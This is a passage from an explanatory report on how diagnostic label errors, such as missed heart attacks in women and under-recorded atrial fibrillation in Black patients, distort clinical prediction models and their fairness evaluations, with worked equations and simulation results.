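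Any lower cutoff will produce more diagnoses, so the increase does not prove that the original test had missed heart attacks. Mills and colleagues point out that no gold standard for the diagnosis is independent of troponin. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the patients' outcomes. Within a year, 25% of the 56 additional women diagnosed had died or had another heart attack, compared with 24% of the women the ordinary test had identified and 4% of the women without a heart attack. The difference remained after adjustment for age, kidney function and diabetes.

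These women were at high risk, but some may not have had a heart attack. Shah, Ferry and Mills report from several population studies that troponin also predicts death in people without acute illness. Only one of the 56 women had an angiogram, an X-ray of the coronary arteries that could have helped settle the diagnosis. Their doctors had seen a normal troponin result, so they had little reason to order an angiogram.

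The Scottish trial tested the same change in a much larger group of 48,282 patients. Researchers randomly assigned hospitals to switch early or late from the ordinary test to the high-sensitivity test with separate cutoffs for women and men. Every hospital ran both tests throughout, so Lee and colleagues could count the patients whom only the new one identified. The new test and cutoffs increased the number of women with raised troponin by 42% and the number of men by 6%. When doctors reviewed the records, the number of patients with a heart attack caused by disease in the coronary arteries had increased by only 25% among women and by 6% among men. Just under a third of the additional women had had this kind of heart attack, and more than half had heart injury without any sign of a blocked or inadequate blood supply. A developer who labelled every woman above the new cutoff as having had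 a heart attack would therefore miss fewer cases but add many false ones.

Even with separate cutoffs, reviewers diagnosed this kind of heart attack in 9% of the women and 12% of the men. The remaining gap may be real, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have missed cases in women, who had angiograms about half as often as men. Such missed cases would be an effect of undertesting, which means testing one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Undertesting can affect the reference standard itself, as with the missing echocardiograms in the study by Rye and colleagues.

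Better detection did not clearly help the women. Before the switch, 18% of women with raised troponin had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 17% afterwards. After adjustment, the result was compatible with a risk between 8% lower and 33% higher after the switch. Women also remained about half as likely as men to have a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery (15% against 34%).

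Neither Scottish study shows whether separate cutoffs are better than a shared one on the same test in ordinary care, and other studies conflict. Shah, Ferry and Mills describe two European studies of troponin T. In one, separate cutoffs raised the share of women with a diagnosis from 16% to 22%, while in the other they made no difference. In *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*, Bima (2025) reports that separate cutoffs changed the diagnosis of only 27 patients (0.4%) in an international study. Twelve women gained a heart attack diagnosis and 15 men lost one. The researchers concluded that a shared cutoff was equally accurate in both sexes and that separate ones introduced a disparity. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* describes a Swedish study of 12,489 patients in which diagnoses rose by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in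 men after hospitals adopted separate cutoffs. The men's cutoff is higher than a shared one on the same test, which should reduce diagnoses in men, so their increase probably came from a change of test.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. In hospitals that already use a low shared cutoff, a separate cutoff for women will identify fewer additional women. Researchers who select participants, instead of including every suspected patient, tend to enrol a smaller share of women (32% to 38%, compared with 45% in Edinburgh) and may leave out those who are hardest to diagnose. If the reference standard defines a heart attack partly by the shared cutoff, that cutoff will look accurate. By early 2026, the BC Centre for Improved Cardiovascular Health's *Hs-cTn*, a trial of a lower cutoff for women, had finished recruiting, and Herlev Hospital's *A study of population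 and sex specific troponin cutoffs* was still enrolling patients in Denmark.

The cardiology societies changed the definition of a heart attack in August 2026 without waiting for these trials. The new definition uses separate cutoffs for men and women to determine whether a patient has heart injury (Nedungadi, *Top Things to Know*, 2026). Its main category of heart attack now includes those caused by spasms and tears of the coronary arteries, which are more common causes in women than in men (World Heart Federation, *A new definition of heart attack will help improve the diagnosis*, 2026). As hospitals adopt the definition, the number of heart attacks recorded in women will probably increase even if the true rate stays the same.

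### Heart attacks found on a later ECG

Some heart attacks leave a permanent mark on the ECG, called a pathological Q wave, so researchers can look for past heart attacks in people who never saw a doctor about them. Hummel and colleagues did this in HELIUS, a study of 21,614 Amsterdam residents recruited at random within ethnic groups. They counted a heart attack as recognised if the participant reported one, and as unrecognised if the ECG showed the mark but the participant reported no heart attack.

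Unrecognised heart attacks were more common in men (0.6%) than in women (0.3%), as were heart attacks overall. The share of all heart attacks that went unrecognised is more useful for assessing labels, and it was 21.0% in women (37 of 176) and 18.4% in men (58 of 315). Because the numbers were small, the odds that a heart attack had gone unrecognised, adjusted for age and ethnicity, could have been anywhere from 34% lower to 75% higher in women than in men. Most earlier studies found a larger unrecognised share in women.

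Although the totals for women and men were similar, the difference between the sexes ran in opposite directions across ethnic groups. Among participants of Dutch origin, 42% of women's heart attacks and 28% of men's were unrecognised. The figures were 25% for women and 6.5% for men in the South-Asian Surinamese group, and 6% for women and 17.5% for men in the Turkish group. Some of these percentages are based on only three or four people, but a statistical test suggested that the variation between groups was more than chance. Hummel and colleagues suspect that language plays a part, because the share was higher among women in the groups whose members mostly grew up speaking Dutch and higher among men in the others. A developer who compared only women with men could miss errors that cancel out when ethnic groups are combined.

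Among women who had had a heart attack, those with less education unexpectedly had about a quarter of the odds of an unrecognised one compared with better-educated women. Women with diabetes also had about a quarter of the odds compared with women without it. Hummel and colleagues suggest that women with diabetes have more check-ups, and that better-educated women may think of themselves as low-risk and be slower to seek care. Doctors may also have discovered some women's diabetes while treating their heart attacks, which could explain part of the diabetes result.

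ECG errors could bias the results in either direction. The ECG misses many past heart attacks, especially small ones. Participants who reported a heart attack counted as cases whatever their ECG showed, so these misses lower only the count of unrecognised heart attacks and make their share too small. The misses may affect women more. In Edinburgh, women with acute coronary syndrome had a median peak troponin of 50 nanograms per litre, compared with 1,230 in men, which suggests smaller heart attacks that are less likely to show on a later ECG.

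False positives would have the opposite effect. If the ECG wrongly flagged two in every 1,000 people who had never had a heart attack, these errors would account for about 42 of the 95 unrecognised cases. This possibility is worth taking seriously because only 16% of the women and 21% of the men in the unrecognised group reported chest pain, compared with 33% of all women and 29% of all men in the study. Healthy people with unusual ECGs would have little chest pain, but so might people with silent heart attacks. However, Hummel and colleagues found few Q waves among participants who appeared healthy, which is evidence against false positives.

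Missing a heart attack affects the patient's treatment. None of the 37 women and only two of the 58 men with an unrecognised heart attack were taking the recommended combination of preventive medicines, compared with 28% of women and 41% of men whose heart attack had been recognised.

### Atrial fibrillation and race

Atrial fibrillation is recorded less often in Black Americans than in White Americans, even though Black Americans have higher rates of high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity, which all make it more likely. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Tamirisa, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2021) reviews possible explanations. Doctors may miss more cases in Black patients, who can have more difficulty getting care. Biology may also contribute, because White people have, on average, a larger left atrium, the chamber where the abnormal rhythm often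 starts, than some Black populations do. In one analysis of White and Black Americans, the risk rose by 13% with every 10% increase in European ancestry, but this is hard to interpret because ancestry may also be associated with access to care.

Because atrial fibrillation can come and go, researchers need to record the heart for days or longer to find missed cases. Heckbert and colleagues (2020) did this with 1,556 participants in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), a long-running American study, who wore an ECG patch for 14 days after about 14 years of follow-up. Tamirisa and colleagues report the results.

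| Group | Atrial fibrillation found in ordinary care | Atrial fibrillation found by the 14-day patch |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Black | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Hispanic | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Chinese | 9.9% | 5.2% |

The large gap in atrial fibrillation rates between Black and White participants in ordinary care almost disappeared when everybody wore the same patch monitor, as we would expect if doctors had been missing cases in Black patients. But the patch detected atrial fibrillation in only about 25 Black participants. A rough calculation from the percentages gives a Black rate 0.90 times the White rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.45. The ratio in ordinary care was 0.58, just inside this interval, so the patch results are compatible with no difference and also with one as large as in ordinary care.

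*Atrial fibrillation* (Trohman, Huang and Sharma, 2023) reports that the patch found atrial fibrillation at similar rates in Black and White participants without a diagnosis (about 4% in both groups, judging from the published percentages). The rate should have been higher among Black participants if doctors had missed more of their cases. The groups differed mainly among people who already had a diagnosis, where the patch picked up the rhythm in 42% of Black participants and 28% of White ones. One possible reason is that doctors diagnosed Black participants only when the rhythm was frequent or constant. The patch recorded for two weeks, so it could still have missed many people with rarer episodes.

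Other monitoring studies have found a gap between racial groups. Rooney and colleagues (2019; also summarised by Tamirisa and colleagues) used a similar patch and found undiagnosed atrial fibrillation in 2.1% of Black men compared with 3.3% of White men, and in 1.6% of Black women compared with 2.5% of White women. Lau and colleagues (2013) followed 2,580 people with implanted heart devices for two and a half years. The devices recorded episodes longer than six minutes in 8% to 10% of the Black, Chinese and Japanese patients and in 18% of the White patients. These results suggest a real difference, but they also depend on few cases. Judging by the published percentages, Rooney and colleagues found atrial fibrillation in about a dozen Black participants, and Lau and colleagues had only 73 Black patients.

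In *Post-stroke atrial fibrillation detection with insertable cardiac monitors in older adults*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 9,284 Medicare patients with no previous diagnosis of atrial fibrillation who had received a heart monitor under the skin after a stroke, a TIA or another clot. Within a year, 16.5% of the Black patients and 25.2% of the White patients had been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Clinics had checked the Black patients' monitors less often, and 18.8% of Black patients had no recorded check in the first 90 days, compared with 13.7% of White patients. To see whether this explained the gap, Ko and colleagues compared diagnosis rates after day 90, with and without adjusting for the number of earlier checks. Black patients' rate was 0.64 times that of White patients in both analyses, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.83 after adjustment.

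If doctors had previously missed more atrial fibrillation in Black patients, continuous monitoring should have found more new cases among them. The lower rate is therefore evidence of a real difference, but it is weaker evidence because Ko and colleagues took the diagnoses from insurance claims, not the monitors' recordings. A clinician had to review the recording, make the diagnosis and enter a code, and Black patients' cases could have been lost at any of these steps. The adjustment for monitoring may also have been too crude. Patients whose monitors had more checks were not clearly more likely to receive a diagnosis, and Ko and colleagues acknowledge that claims may not capture how often clinics received or reviewed the data. Adjusting for a poor measure of monitoring would leave most of the gap in place even if differences in monitoring caused it.

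Comparing atrial fibrillation rates among stroke patients can also mislead, because high blood pressure causes strokes too. In a group where high blood pressure is more common, a smaller share of stroke patients will have atrial fibrillation, even if the rhythm is equally common in the group as a whole. The same problem affects *Assessing ascertainment bias in atrial fibrillation across US minority groups* (Hulstaert, Boehme and colleagues, 2024), which compared insured American adults in general with those who had recently had a stroke, on the assumption that hospitals routinely check stroke patients' heart rhythm. Among all adults, recorded atrial fibrillation was 46% less common in Asian patients and 65% less common in Hispanic patients than in White patients. After a stroke, the gaps were only 22% and 24%, which suggests that ordinary care misses many cases in both groups. For Black patients,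 the gap did not shrink and appears to have grown, from 17% to about 25%. The second figure has to be worked out by elimination because the published summary lists the stroke percentages in the wrong order.

*The Sensitivity of the Method Used to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (Prineas, Soliman and colleagues, 2009) provides evidence of both missed diagnosis and a real difference in how common the condition is among Black and White Americans. Researchers asked 18,833 Black and White Americans aged 45 or over whether a health professional had ever told them they had atrial fibrillation. Health workers later visited them at home and took one ECG from each. When the researchers counted everyone with an abnormal ECG or a reported diagnosis, Black participants' odds of having the condition were 0.71 times those of White participants. When they used the ECG alone, the figure was 0.40. They concluded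 that more sensitive methods shrink the gap, and that long-term monitoring might remove or even reverse it.

However, most of the additional cases came from the interview, and some participants may have misunderstood the question. False reports from an equal share of each group would shrink the relative gap between the groups, even if the true rates stayed the same. For example, the ECG found atrial fibrillation in 0.7% of Black participants and 1.8% of White participants, a ratio of 0.39. If another 6% of each group wrongly reported the diagnosis, the rates would be 6.7% and 7.8%, and the ratio would rise to 0.86.

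The ECG results are more informative because everyone had the same test, whether or not a doctor suspected a problem. Atrial fibrillation on the ECG was less than half as common in Black participants as in White participants, which suggests a real difference, at least in the persistent form that a single ECG can catch. But among the people who had it, only about three in ten Black participants reported a diagnosis, compared with about two-thirds of White participants. Some may have been diagnosed without knowing the condition's name. If the answers are roughly right, a label based on diagnosis would have made atrial fibrillation look about six times as common in White participants as in Black participants, instead of the roughly two and a half times found by ECG.

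## How unequal label errors change a model's predictions

Labels can miss a larger share of disease in one group than in another, as English GP records do with heart attacks in women compared with men. A short equation gives the effect of this difference on a model trained with those labels.

### The label error equation

Take a set of women whose inputs are identical, so that the model must give them all the same estimate. Their true risk, p, is the share who have or will develop the disease. Write se for the label's sensitivity among them and sp for its specificity. A woman can get a "yes" label because she has the disease and the label captures it, which happens to a share se × p of the women. She can also get one by mistake when she is healthy, which happens to a share (1 − sp) × (1 − p). The labelled risk, q, is the sum:

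q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

A flexible model with enough training data will predict q, because training fits its estimates to the rate of "yes" labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the equation in a general form where both error rates can differ from patient to patient.

Suppose that women and men at a clinic both have a true risk of 10%. The label has no false positives, but it captures only 60% of women's cases and 90% of men's. The model therefore learns a risk of 6% for women (0.6 × 10%) and 9% for men (0.9 × 10%). If the clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk above 7.5%, it will treat the men but not the women. Women would need a true risk above 12.5% to get treatment, compared with about 8.3% for men.

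Gaps in real records can be smaller or larger than this. With the sensitivities from the GP records (74% for women and 80% for men), a model would predict a true risk of 10% as 7.4% for women and 8.0% for men, and few clinics would have a threshold between those figures. With the sensitivities from the home-visit study of atrial fibrillation, it would predict the same true risk as about 3% for Black patients and 6.7% for White patients.

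The clinic's model looks perfectly calibrated when the developer tests it against its own labels. It predicts 60 cases among 1,000 women and 90 among 1,000 men, the same numbers as in the labels. But 100 people of each sex actually have the disease, so the ratio of actual to predicted cases is 1.67 for women and 1.11 for men.

Diabetes provides a real example, because a national American health survey gave participants a blood test and also asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicted a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Judged against a label that also used the blood test, the model underestimated risk in every group, most clearly for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race among the inputs did not prevent this, because the model could learn only each group's rate of diagnosed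 diabetes.

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for chronic kidney disease in British records. Doctors test people with diabetes for it far more often than other people. The researchers estimated that if doctors had tested patients without diabetes as often, they would have diagnosed 1.55 times as many of them as an ordinary model predicted. This ratio is close to the women's 1.67 in the invented example, but it is weaker evidence than the diabetes survey. Nobody tested the missing patients, so the figure depends on the researchers' assumptions about how the disease progresses and when doctors test for it.

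### Ranking within and across groups

Many clinics use a model to rank patients, for example to fill a limited number of places in a programme. Rearranging the equation shows how label errors affect the order:

q = (1 − sp) + (se + sp − 1) × p

If se and sp are the same for all women, the difference between two women's labelled risks is their true difference multiplied by se + sp − 1. This multiplier is positive for any label that is better than guessing, so the woman with the higher true risk also has the higher labelled risk. In the clinic example, label errors shrink the differences between women to 60% of their true size and those between men to 90%, but a programme open only to women would still select those at highest true risk.

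The ranking can be wrong when women and men compete for the same places. A woman with a true risk of 12% gets an estimate of 7.2%, and a man with a true risk of 9% gets 8.1%, so the model ranks him above her. Calculating AUROC separately for each sex does not detect this. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) therefore also uses a cross-group version, which is the probability that a random patient with the disease from one group scores higher than a random patient without it from the other.

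For example, suppose that half of each sex has a true risk of 5% and the other half 15%. The model predicts 3% and 9% for these two groups of women, and 4.5% and 13.5% for the men. Measured against true disease status, with ties counting as half, the AUROC is 0.64 within each sex. But a woman with the disease scores above a man without it 40% of the time, while a man with the disease scores above a woman without it 88% of the time. With accurate labels, both figures would be 64%.

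Feature-dependent errors can also change how a model ranks patients by risk within a group. Suppose that a woman without chest pain has a true risk of 15%, but the label captures only 40% of cases among women like her. Another woman has chest pain and a true risk of 10%, and the label captures 80% of cases among women like her. The model predicts a risk of 6% for the first woman and 8% for the second, so it ranks the second woman higher even though her true risk is lower. *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Tjandra and Wiens, 2023) uses the underdiagnosis of cardiovascular disease in women as its example of this kind of error, and points out that most methods for handling label noise assume that errors are unrelated to patients' characteristics.

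Some feature-dependent errors don't change the order in which the model ranks patients by risk. If doctors investigate high-risk patients more thoroughly, label sensitivity rises with true risk, and the model exaggerates the relative differences between patients without reversing them. Menon and colleagues prove that the order also stays the same if errors are most common when the true risk is near 50% and rarer towards either extreme, provided that the miss rate does not rise relative to the false positive rate as risk increases. Mistakes in reading ambiguous scans might fit this pattern, but missed diagnoses in women without chest pain would not, because those errors depend on a symptom rather than on how uncertain the diagnosis is.

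### Leaving sex out of the inputs

Leaving sex out of a model's inputs prevents unequal predictions if the other inputs contain no information about sex. With equal numbers of women and men, the clinic's model would then predict the average labelled risk of 7.5% for everyone. This estimate would still be too low, but women and men with the same true risk would get the same treatment.

Medical records usually contain information that indicates a patient's sex, such as height or prescriptions for contraceptives. If a patient's other inputs make it 80% likely that she is a woman, the model will learn a risk of 6.6% for patients like her (0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 9%), most of the way down to the 6% it would have learned if sex had been an input.

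In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how label errors in one group affect a model's predictions. They withheld sex, ethnicity or another group variable from their models, changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, and tested the models on the original labels. One model looked for disease in chest X-rays, from which a separate model could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). When they changed 20% of women's positive labels, the gap between the shares of men's and women's cases that the disease model found widened from 1 to 9 percentage points.

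In a dataset about employment, ethnicity was much harder to predict from the inputs (AUROC 0.68), and the same change left the gap at 5 points. With larger changes, performance fell in the advantaged group too, as we would expect if the model could not separate the people with wrong labels from the rest and so spread the error over everybody. The two datasets differ in many other ways, but when Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing inputs one at a time from two datasets, the effect of the label errors also weakened, which supports their explanation.

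An input can even improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the disease worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a condition under which this happens. Compare patients who are alike in every other input. If the extra input goes up with the label but down with the true outcome, or the reverse, the model is generally better off without it. (The simple form of the result requires the model's estimate to change in a straight line with that input.)

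Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on data about a programme for patients with complex medical needs, using models that predicted future medical costs. Cost is a flawed label for need, because White patients tend to incur higher costs than equally sick Black patients. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other left out past costs and demographics such as race and sex. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and selected more Black patients for enrolment. Because they removed all these inputs together, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from removing race.

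Leaving out a group variable can also make predictions less accurate when true risks differ between groups. In the diabetes survey, a model without race estimated a risk of 1.15% for some Asian patients whose actual rate was close to 2%. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* reports that, with a screening threshold of 1.5%, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening test likely to benefit them. Dropping sex from a heart attack model would likewise remove a real difference between the sexes, since heart attacks are more common in men, along with the false difference that comes from the labels.

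### False positives when disease is uncommon

The examples so far assume that the label never marks a healthy patient "yes". When a disease is uncommon, even a low rate of such errors matters, because most patients are healthy. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the label correctly marks 40 of them "yes", a sensitivity of 80%. With a specificity of 99%, the label also marks about 9.5 of the 950 healthy patients "yes", and the PPV is 81%. With a specificity of 97%, it marks about 28.5 healthy patients "yes", and the PPV is 58%.

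False positives raise risk estimates most for low-risk patients, while missed cases lower them most for high-risk patients. The table gives the risk a model would learn from each label.

| True risk | Learned risk, 99% specificity | Learned risk, 97% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 18.4% |

With 99% specificity, the label marks 49.5 patients "yes", almost exactly the true number of cases. A developer who compared only the totals would not notice that the label missed ten cases and wrongly marked about as many healthy people "yes". With 97% specificity, the model overestimates the risk of every patient whose true risk is below 13%.

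Unequal errors can therefore push women's estimates up as well as down. The Norwegian chart review found a lower PPV for women's heart failure codes than for men's. If the cause was lower specificity, a model trained on those codes could overestimate many women's risk, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues worry about. Missed cases and false positives can also cancel out on average. In the clinic where both sexes have an average risk of 10%, if the women's label has a specificity of 97% as well as a sensitivity of 60%, the women's average estimate is 8.7%, close to the men's 9%. But a woman with a true risk of 30% gets an estimate of 20%, compared with 27% for a man, while a woman with a true risk of 2% gets 4%, compared with 1.8%. The clinic would give too little care to high-risk women and too much to low-risk women.

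Even errors that affect everybody equally can change who gets treatment. If the label is wrong for 5% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it, a true risk of 10% becomes a labelled risk of 14%. Menon and colleagues show that with errors of this kind, only a threshold of 50% still divides patients as it would with correct labels. Doctors often treat or test at much lower risks, where the model's estimates are too high.

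### Apparent and actual performance

When the test labels have the same errors as the training labels, they can overstate a model's sensitivity, which is the share of cases it finds. Suppose that 100 women have a disease and the label records 60 of them. The model flags 45 of the 60 recorded cases and 10 of the 40 unrecorded ones. The developer, who knows only about the recorded cases, reports a sensitivity of 75% (45 out of 60), but the actual sensitivity is 55% (55 out of 100). The 10 unrecorded cases that the model flagged also count as false alarms in the test.

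*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) works out how far such figures can be from the truth when some cases go unrecorded but nobody is wrongly recorded as a case. With 40 unrecorded cases, the model's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 45%, if it found none of them, to 85%, if it found them all. The reported sensitivity is too high whenever the model finds a smaller share of unrecorded cases than of recorded ones.

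If the label missed women's cases purely at random, the model would find the same share of recorded and unrecorded cases, and the reported 75% would be correct. The overestimate in the example therefore requires feature-dependent error. This is plausible for heart disease because the model learns from the cases that doctors recorded, and if most of the women in those cases had chest pain, the model may miss women without it, as the doctors did.

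Comparisons between groups can mislead in the same way. Suppose that the label records 90 of 100 men with the disease, and the model identifies 68 of those and three of the ten the label misses. Its reported sensitivity is 76% in men, almost the same as the 75% in women, so a fairness check would find no problem. Its actual sensitivity is 71% in men and 55% in women. Fogliato and colleagues studied such errors in criminal justice, where models predict arrests because nobody can observe all offences. They reanalysed COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, assuming that White defendants had committed enough undetected offences to match the recorded rate for Black defendants. For most ways of distributing those offences between high and low scorers, the gaps in the tool's error rates between the two groups were larger than those calculated from arrests.

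Forcing a model to perform equally across groups on flawed labels can harm one group without helping the other. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. The paper's figures imply that an ordinary model finds 100% of the true cases in the first group and 67% in the second. Measured against the flawed labels, however, it appears to find only 50% in the second group. To make the groups look equal, the developer has to accept a model that finds only 50% of the true cases in the first group and still finds 67% in the second.

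Label errors can also make a sound model look unfair. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that performs equally well in two groups, one of which has more random errors in its test labels. The model will appear to do worse in that group because the test counts more of its correct predictions there as mistakes.

A formula in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) makes it possible to calculate the size of this effect on AUROC. It applies when the chance of an error depends only on whether the patient has the disease. Write NPV, the negative predictive value, for the share of patients marked "no" who are in fact healthy. The formula then becomes:

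apparent AUROC = 0.5 + (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose a model has a true AUROC of 0.85 in two groups, and the test labels are the two from the table above, with specificities of 99% and 97% and NPVs of about 99%. The model's AUROC will appear to be 0.78 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. The two-percentage-point difference in label specificity causes the entire gap. Label noise does differ between groups in practice. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of chest X-ray datasets in which the oldest patients had the most label noise.

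Petersen and colleagues add that a model can still learn the correct dividing line between sick and healthy patients from labels with random errors, although it needs more data. This holds for ranking patients within each group, but not for deciding who is above a treatment threshold well below 50%, where even random errors change the risk estimates. A model trained on noisy labels could therefore rank patients correctly within each group and still recommend the wrong treatment for some of them. Training on accurate labels would avoid this problem, even if the model were then tested on noisy ones.

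Software cannot reliably determine whether a gap in measured performance comes from the model or from the test labels. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an auditing tool that tries to assign each gap to one cause. In 48 simulated runs where both causes were present, the tool attributed the gap to the model 21 times and to the labels 27 times.

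## Experiments that add label errors on purpose

To measure how much label errors damage a model, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, and hospital data rarely contain that information. If nobody tested a woman for a heart attack, researchers cannot look up later whether she had one. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, give this as their reason for simulating patients. Label errors also complicate comparisons of a model's performance between groups in real data. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, point out that researchers can attribute a performance gap to the model only if the test labels are largely correct in every group.

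In these experiments, researchers start with labels that they know or assume to be correct and add errors themselves. Typically they change some of one group's "yes" labels to "no", train one model on the altered labels and another on the originals, and test both against the original labels. Apart from chance, any difference between the two models comes from the added errors. The experiments test the middle step of Chen and colleagues' argument, that unequal label noise leads to unequal predictions.

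### Untested patients with a "no" label

In 2022, Chang and colleagues studied a common shortcut that can create unequal errors. Developers often define a disease by a laboratory result and label every untested patient "no". Let Y be 1 if a patient has the disease, and let T be 1 if a doctor tested for it. If the test is perfectly accurate, the label is:

L = Y × T

The label is then wrong only for patients who have the disease and whom nobody tested.

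Chang and colleagues use the term "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, because a patient's true disease status is unknown without a test. Undertesting is narrower and means that one group is tested less often than another at the same level of risk. If men have more heart disease than women, doctors who apply one rule to everybody will test men more often without undertesting women. A group at higher risk can also be undertested when testing rates are equal. Undertesting causes no label errors if every untested patient is healthy.

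They judged models by two gaps in ranking. The within-group gap is the difference in AUROC between the two groups, each measured only among its own patients. A cross-group AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients with the disease in one group above healthy patients in the other. The cross-group gap is the difference between the two such AUROCs, for example between that of women with the disease against healthy men and that of men with the disease against healthy women.

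### When undertesting causes no gap

Chang and colleagues proved that, with enough training data, both gaps shrink to zero in three situations. In the simplest one, the two groups have the same mix of inputs, patients with the same inputs have the same risk in either group, and the model is not given group membership. The model then cannot treat the groups differently, even if doctors test only one of them, but its predictions may still be badly wrong for both.

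In another situation, patients with the same inputs have the same risk, but one group has more high-risk patients. Suppose this group is men, and doctors require a higher risk before they test a woman. Doctors then find the men's cases and miss most of the women's when the risk is between the two thresholds. Women make up a smaller share of patients as risk rises in this range, so the share of cases that doctors miss falls. Menon and colleagues had already proved that errors of this kind leave the ranking of patients by risk intact. If doctors instead set the higher threshold for men, the missed share rises with risk between the two thresholds, and the model can learn to rank a higher-risk patient below a lower-risk one.

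The remaining proof covers groups in which the same inputs imply different risks, as they would if nausea were a stronger sign of a heart attack in women than in men. It assumes that the model knows each patient's group. There is no gap if the doctors' testing rule ranks patients within each group in order of true risk. This condition can hold even if doctors set the threshold for women too high, but not if they test a low-risk woman ahead of a high-risk one. A rule based mainly on chest pain would break the condition if some women without chest pain were at higher risk than women with it.

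The proofs for groups that differ assume that a patient's inputs completely determine whether she has the disease, and that doctors test at least a few patients at every level of risk. Under these assumptions, only patients with the disease can get a "yes" label, and each of them has some chance of getting one. Real inputs predict heart disease much less well, so label errors can preserve the order of patients within each sex and still distort comparisons between the sexes, as they did in the invented clinic.

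### Simulated patients

To see what happens outside these situations, Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten measurements each. A patient had the disease if the measurements, after rounding, added up to more than five. Simulated doctors tested everyone whose total was above a threshold and 5% of the rest. With the threshold at five, they missed no cases. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 patients, tested it on the true disease status of 20,000 others, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the median results when one group was at higher risk and the model was not given the patients' groups.

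| Group with a testing threshold of seven | AUROC, lower-risk group | AUROC, higher-risk group | Within-group gap | Cross-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| Lower-risk group | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Higher-risk group | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.166 |

Undertesting the lower-risk group made little difference, even though the labels missed nearly all of its cases. Undertesting the higher-risk group made both gaps several times larger. Chang and colleagues explain that most patients with the disease are in the higher-risk group, so undertesting it hides more cases. When undertested, 68% of the higher-risk group had wrong labels, compared with 26% of the lower-risk group. With a less extreme threshold, which made 38% of the higher-risk group's labels wrong, the gaps were only 0.014 and 0.075. The number of hidden cases therefore seems to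 explain much of the contrast in the table.

The errors also harmed the group whose labels were all correct. When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the lower-risk group had the lower AUROC (0.850 against 0.900). This is probably because the lower-risk group's cases had totals only just above five, a range in which most of the higher-risk group's cases were now labeled "no". A developer who assumed that the group with the worse AUROC had the worse labels would have tried to correct the wrong group's labels.

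In another set of simulations, the researchers changed which measurements indicated disease in one group, while doctors kept using the old testing rule, with the same threshold of five for everybody. When four of the ten measurements had the opposite meaning in that group, the within-group gap was 0.134, compared with 0.002 when they had the same meaning in both groups. A uniform testing rule can therefore produce unequal performance if it suits only one group's form of the disease.

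This set of simulations also included groups that were identical except for how often doctors tested them. With a threshold of seven for one group and five for the other, the within-group gap was 0.143 and the cross-group gap was 0.376. Patients with the disease from the undertested group outscored healthy patients from the other group only 62% of the time. The proof for identical groups did not apply because the model had apparently received each patient's group as an input, and could learn that members of the undertested group rarely had a "yes" label. In theory, unlimited training data would have removed these gaps too, since every patient with the disease had at least a 5% chance of a test, but the training set of 2,000 patients was too small.

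### Testing rates in real hospitals

Chang and colleagues also checked whether testing rates differ in practice, using MIMIC-IV, a public Boston hospital dataset that many developers use to train models. They compared about 338,000 admissions of White patients with about 80,000 of Black patients. Black patients received seven of nine common tests less often. For example, doctors ordered a basic metabolic panel in 63.7% of Black patients' admissions and 71.3% of White patients'. For BNP, a blood test that helps doctors diagnose heart failure, the figures were 3.5% and 3.8%. Troponin testing did not clearly differ (8.6% and 8.7%). The researchers caution that these figures alone do not prove undertesting, because they do not compare patients at equal risk.

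Their caution was justified. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at the same Boston hospital and a Michigan hospital. They matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, a nurse's rating of how urgently the patient needs care. In Boston, matching shrank the gap in how often patients received a complete blood count from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. Much of the original gap may have been due to age, since the White patients' median age was nine years higher before matching.

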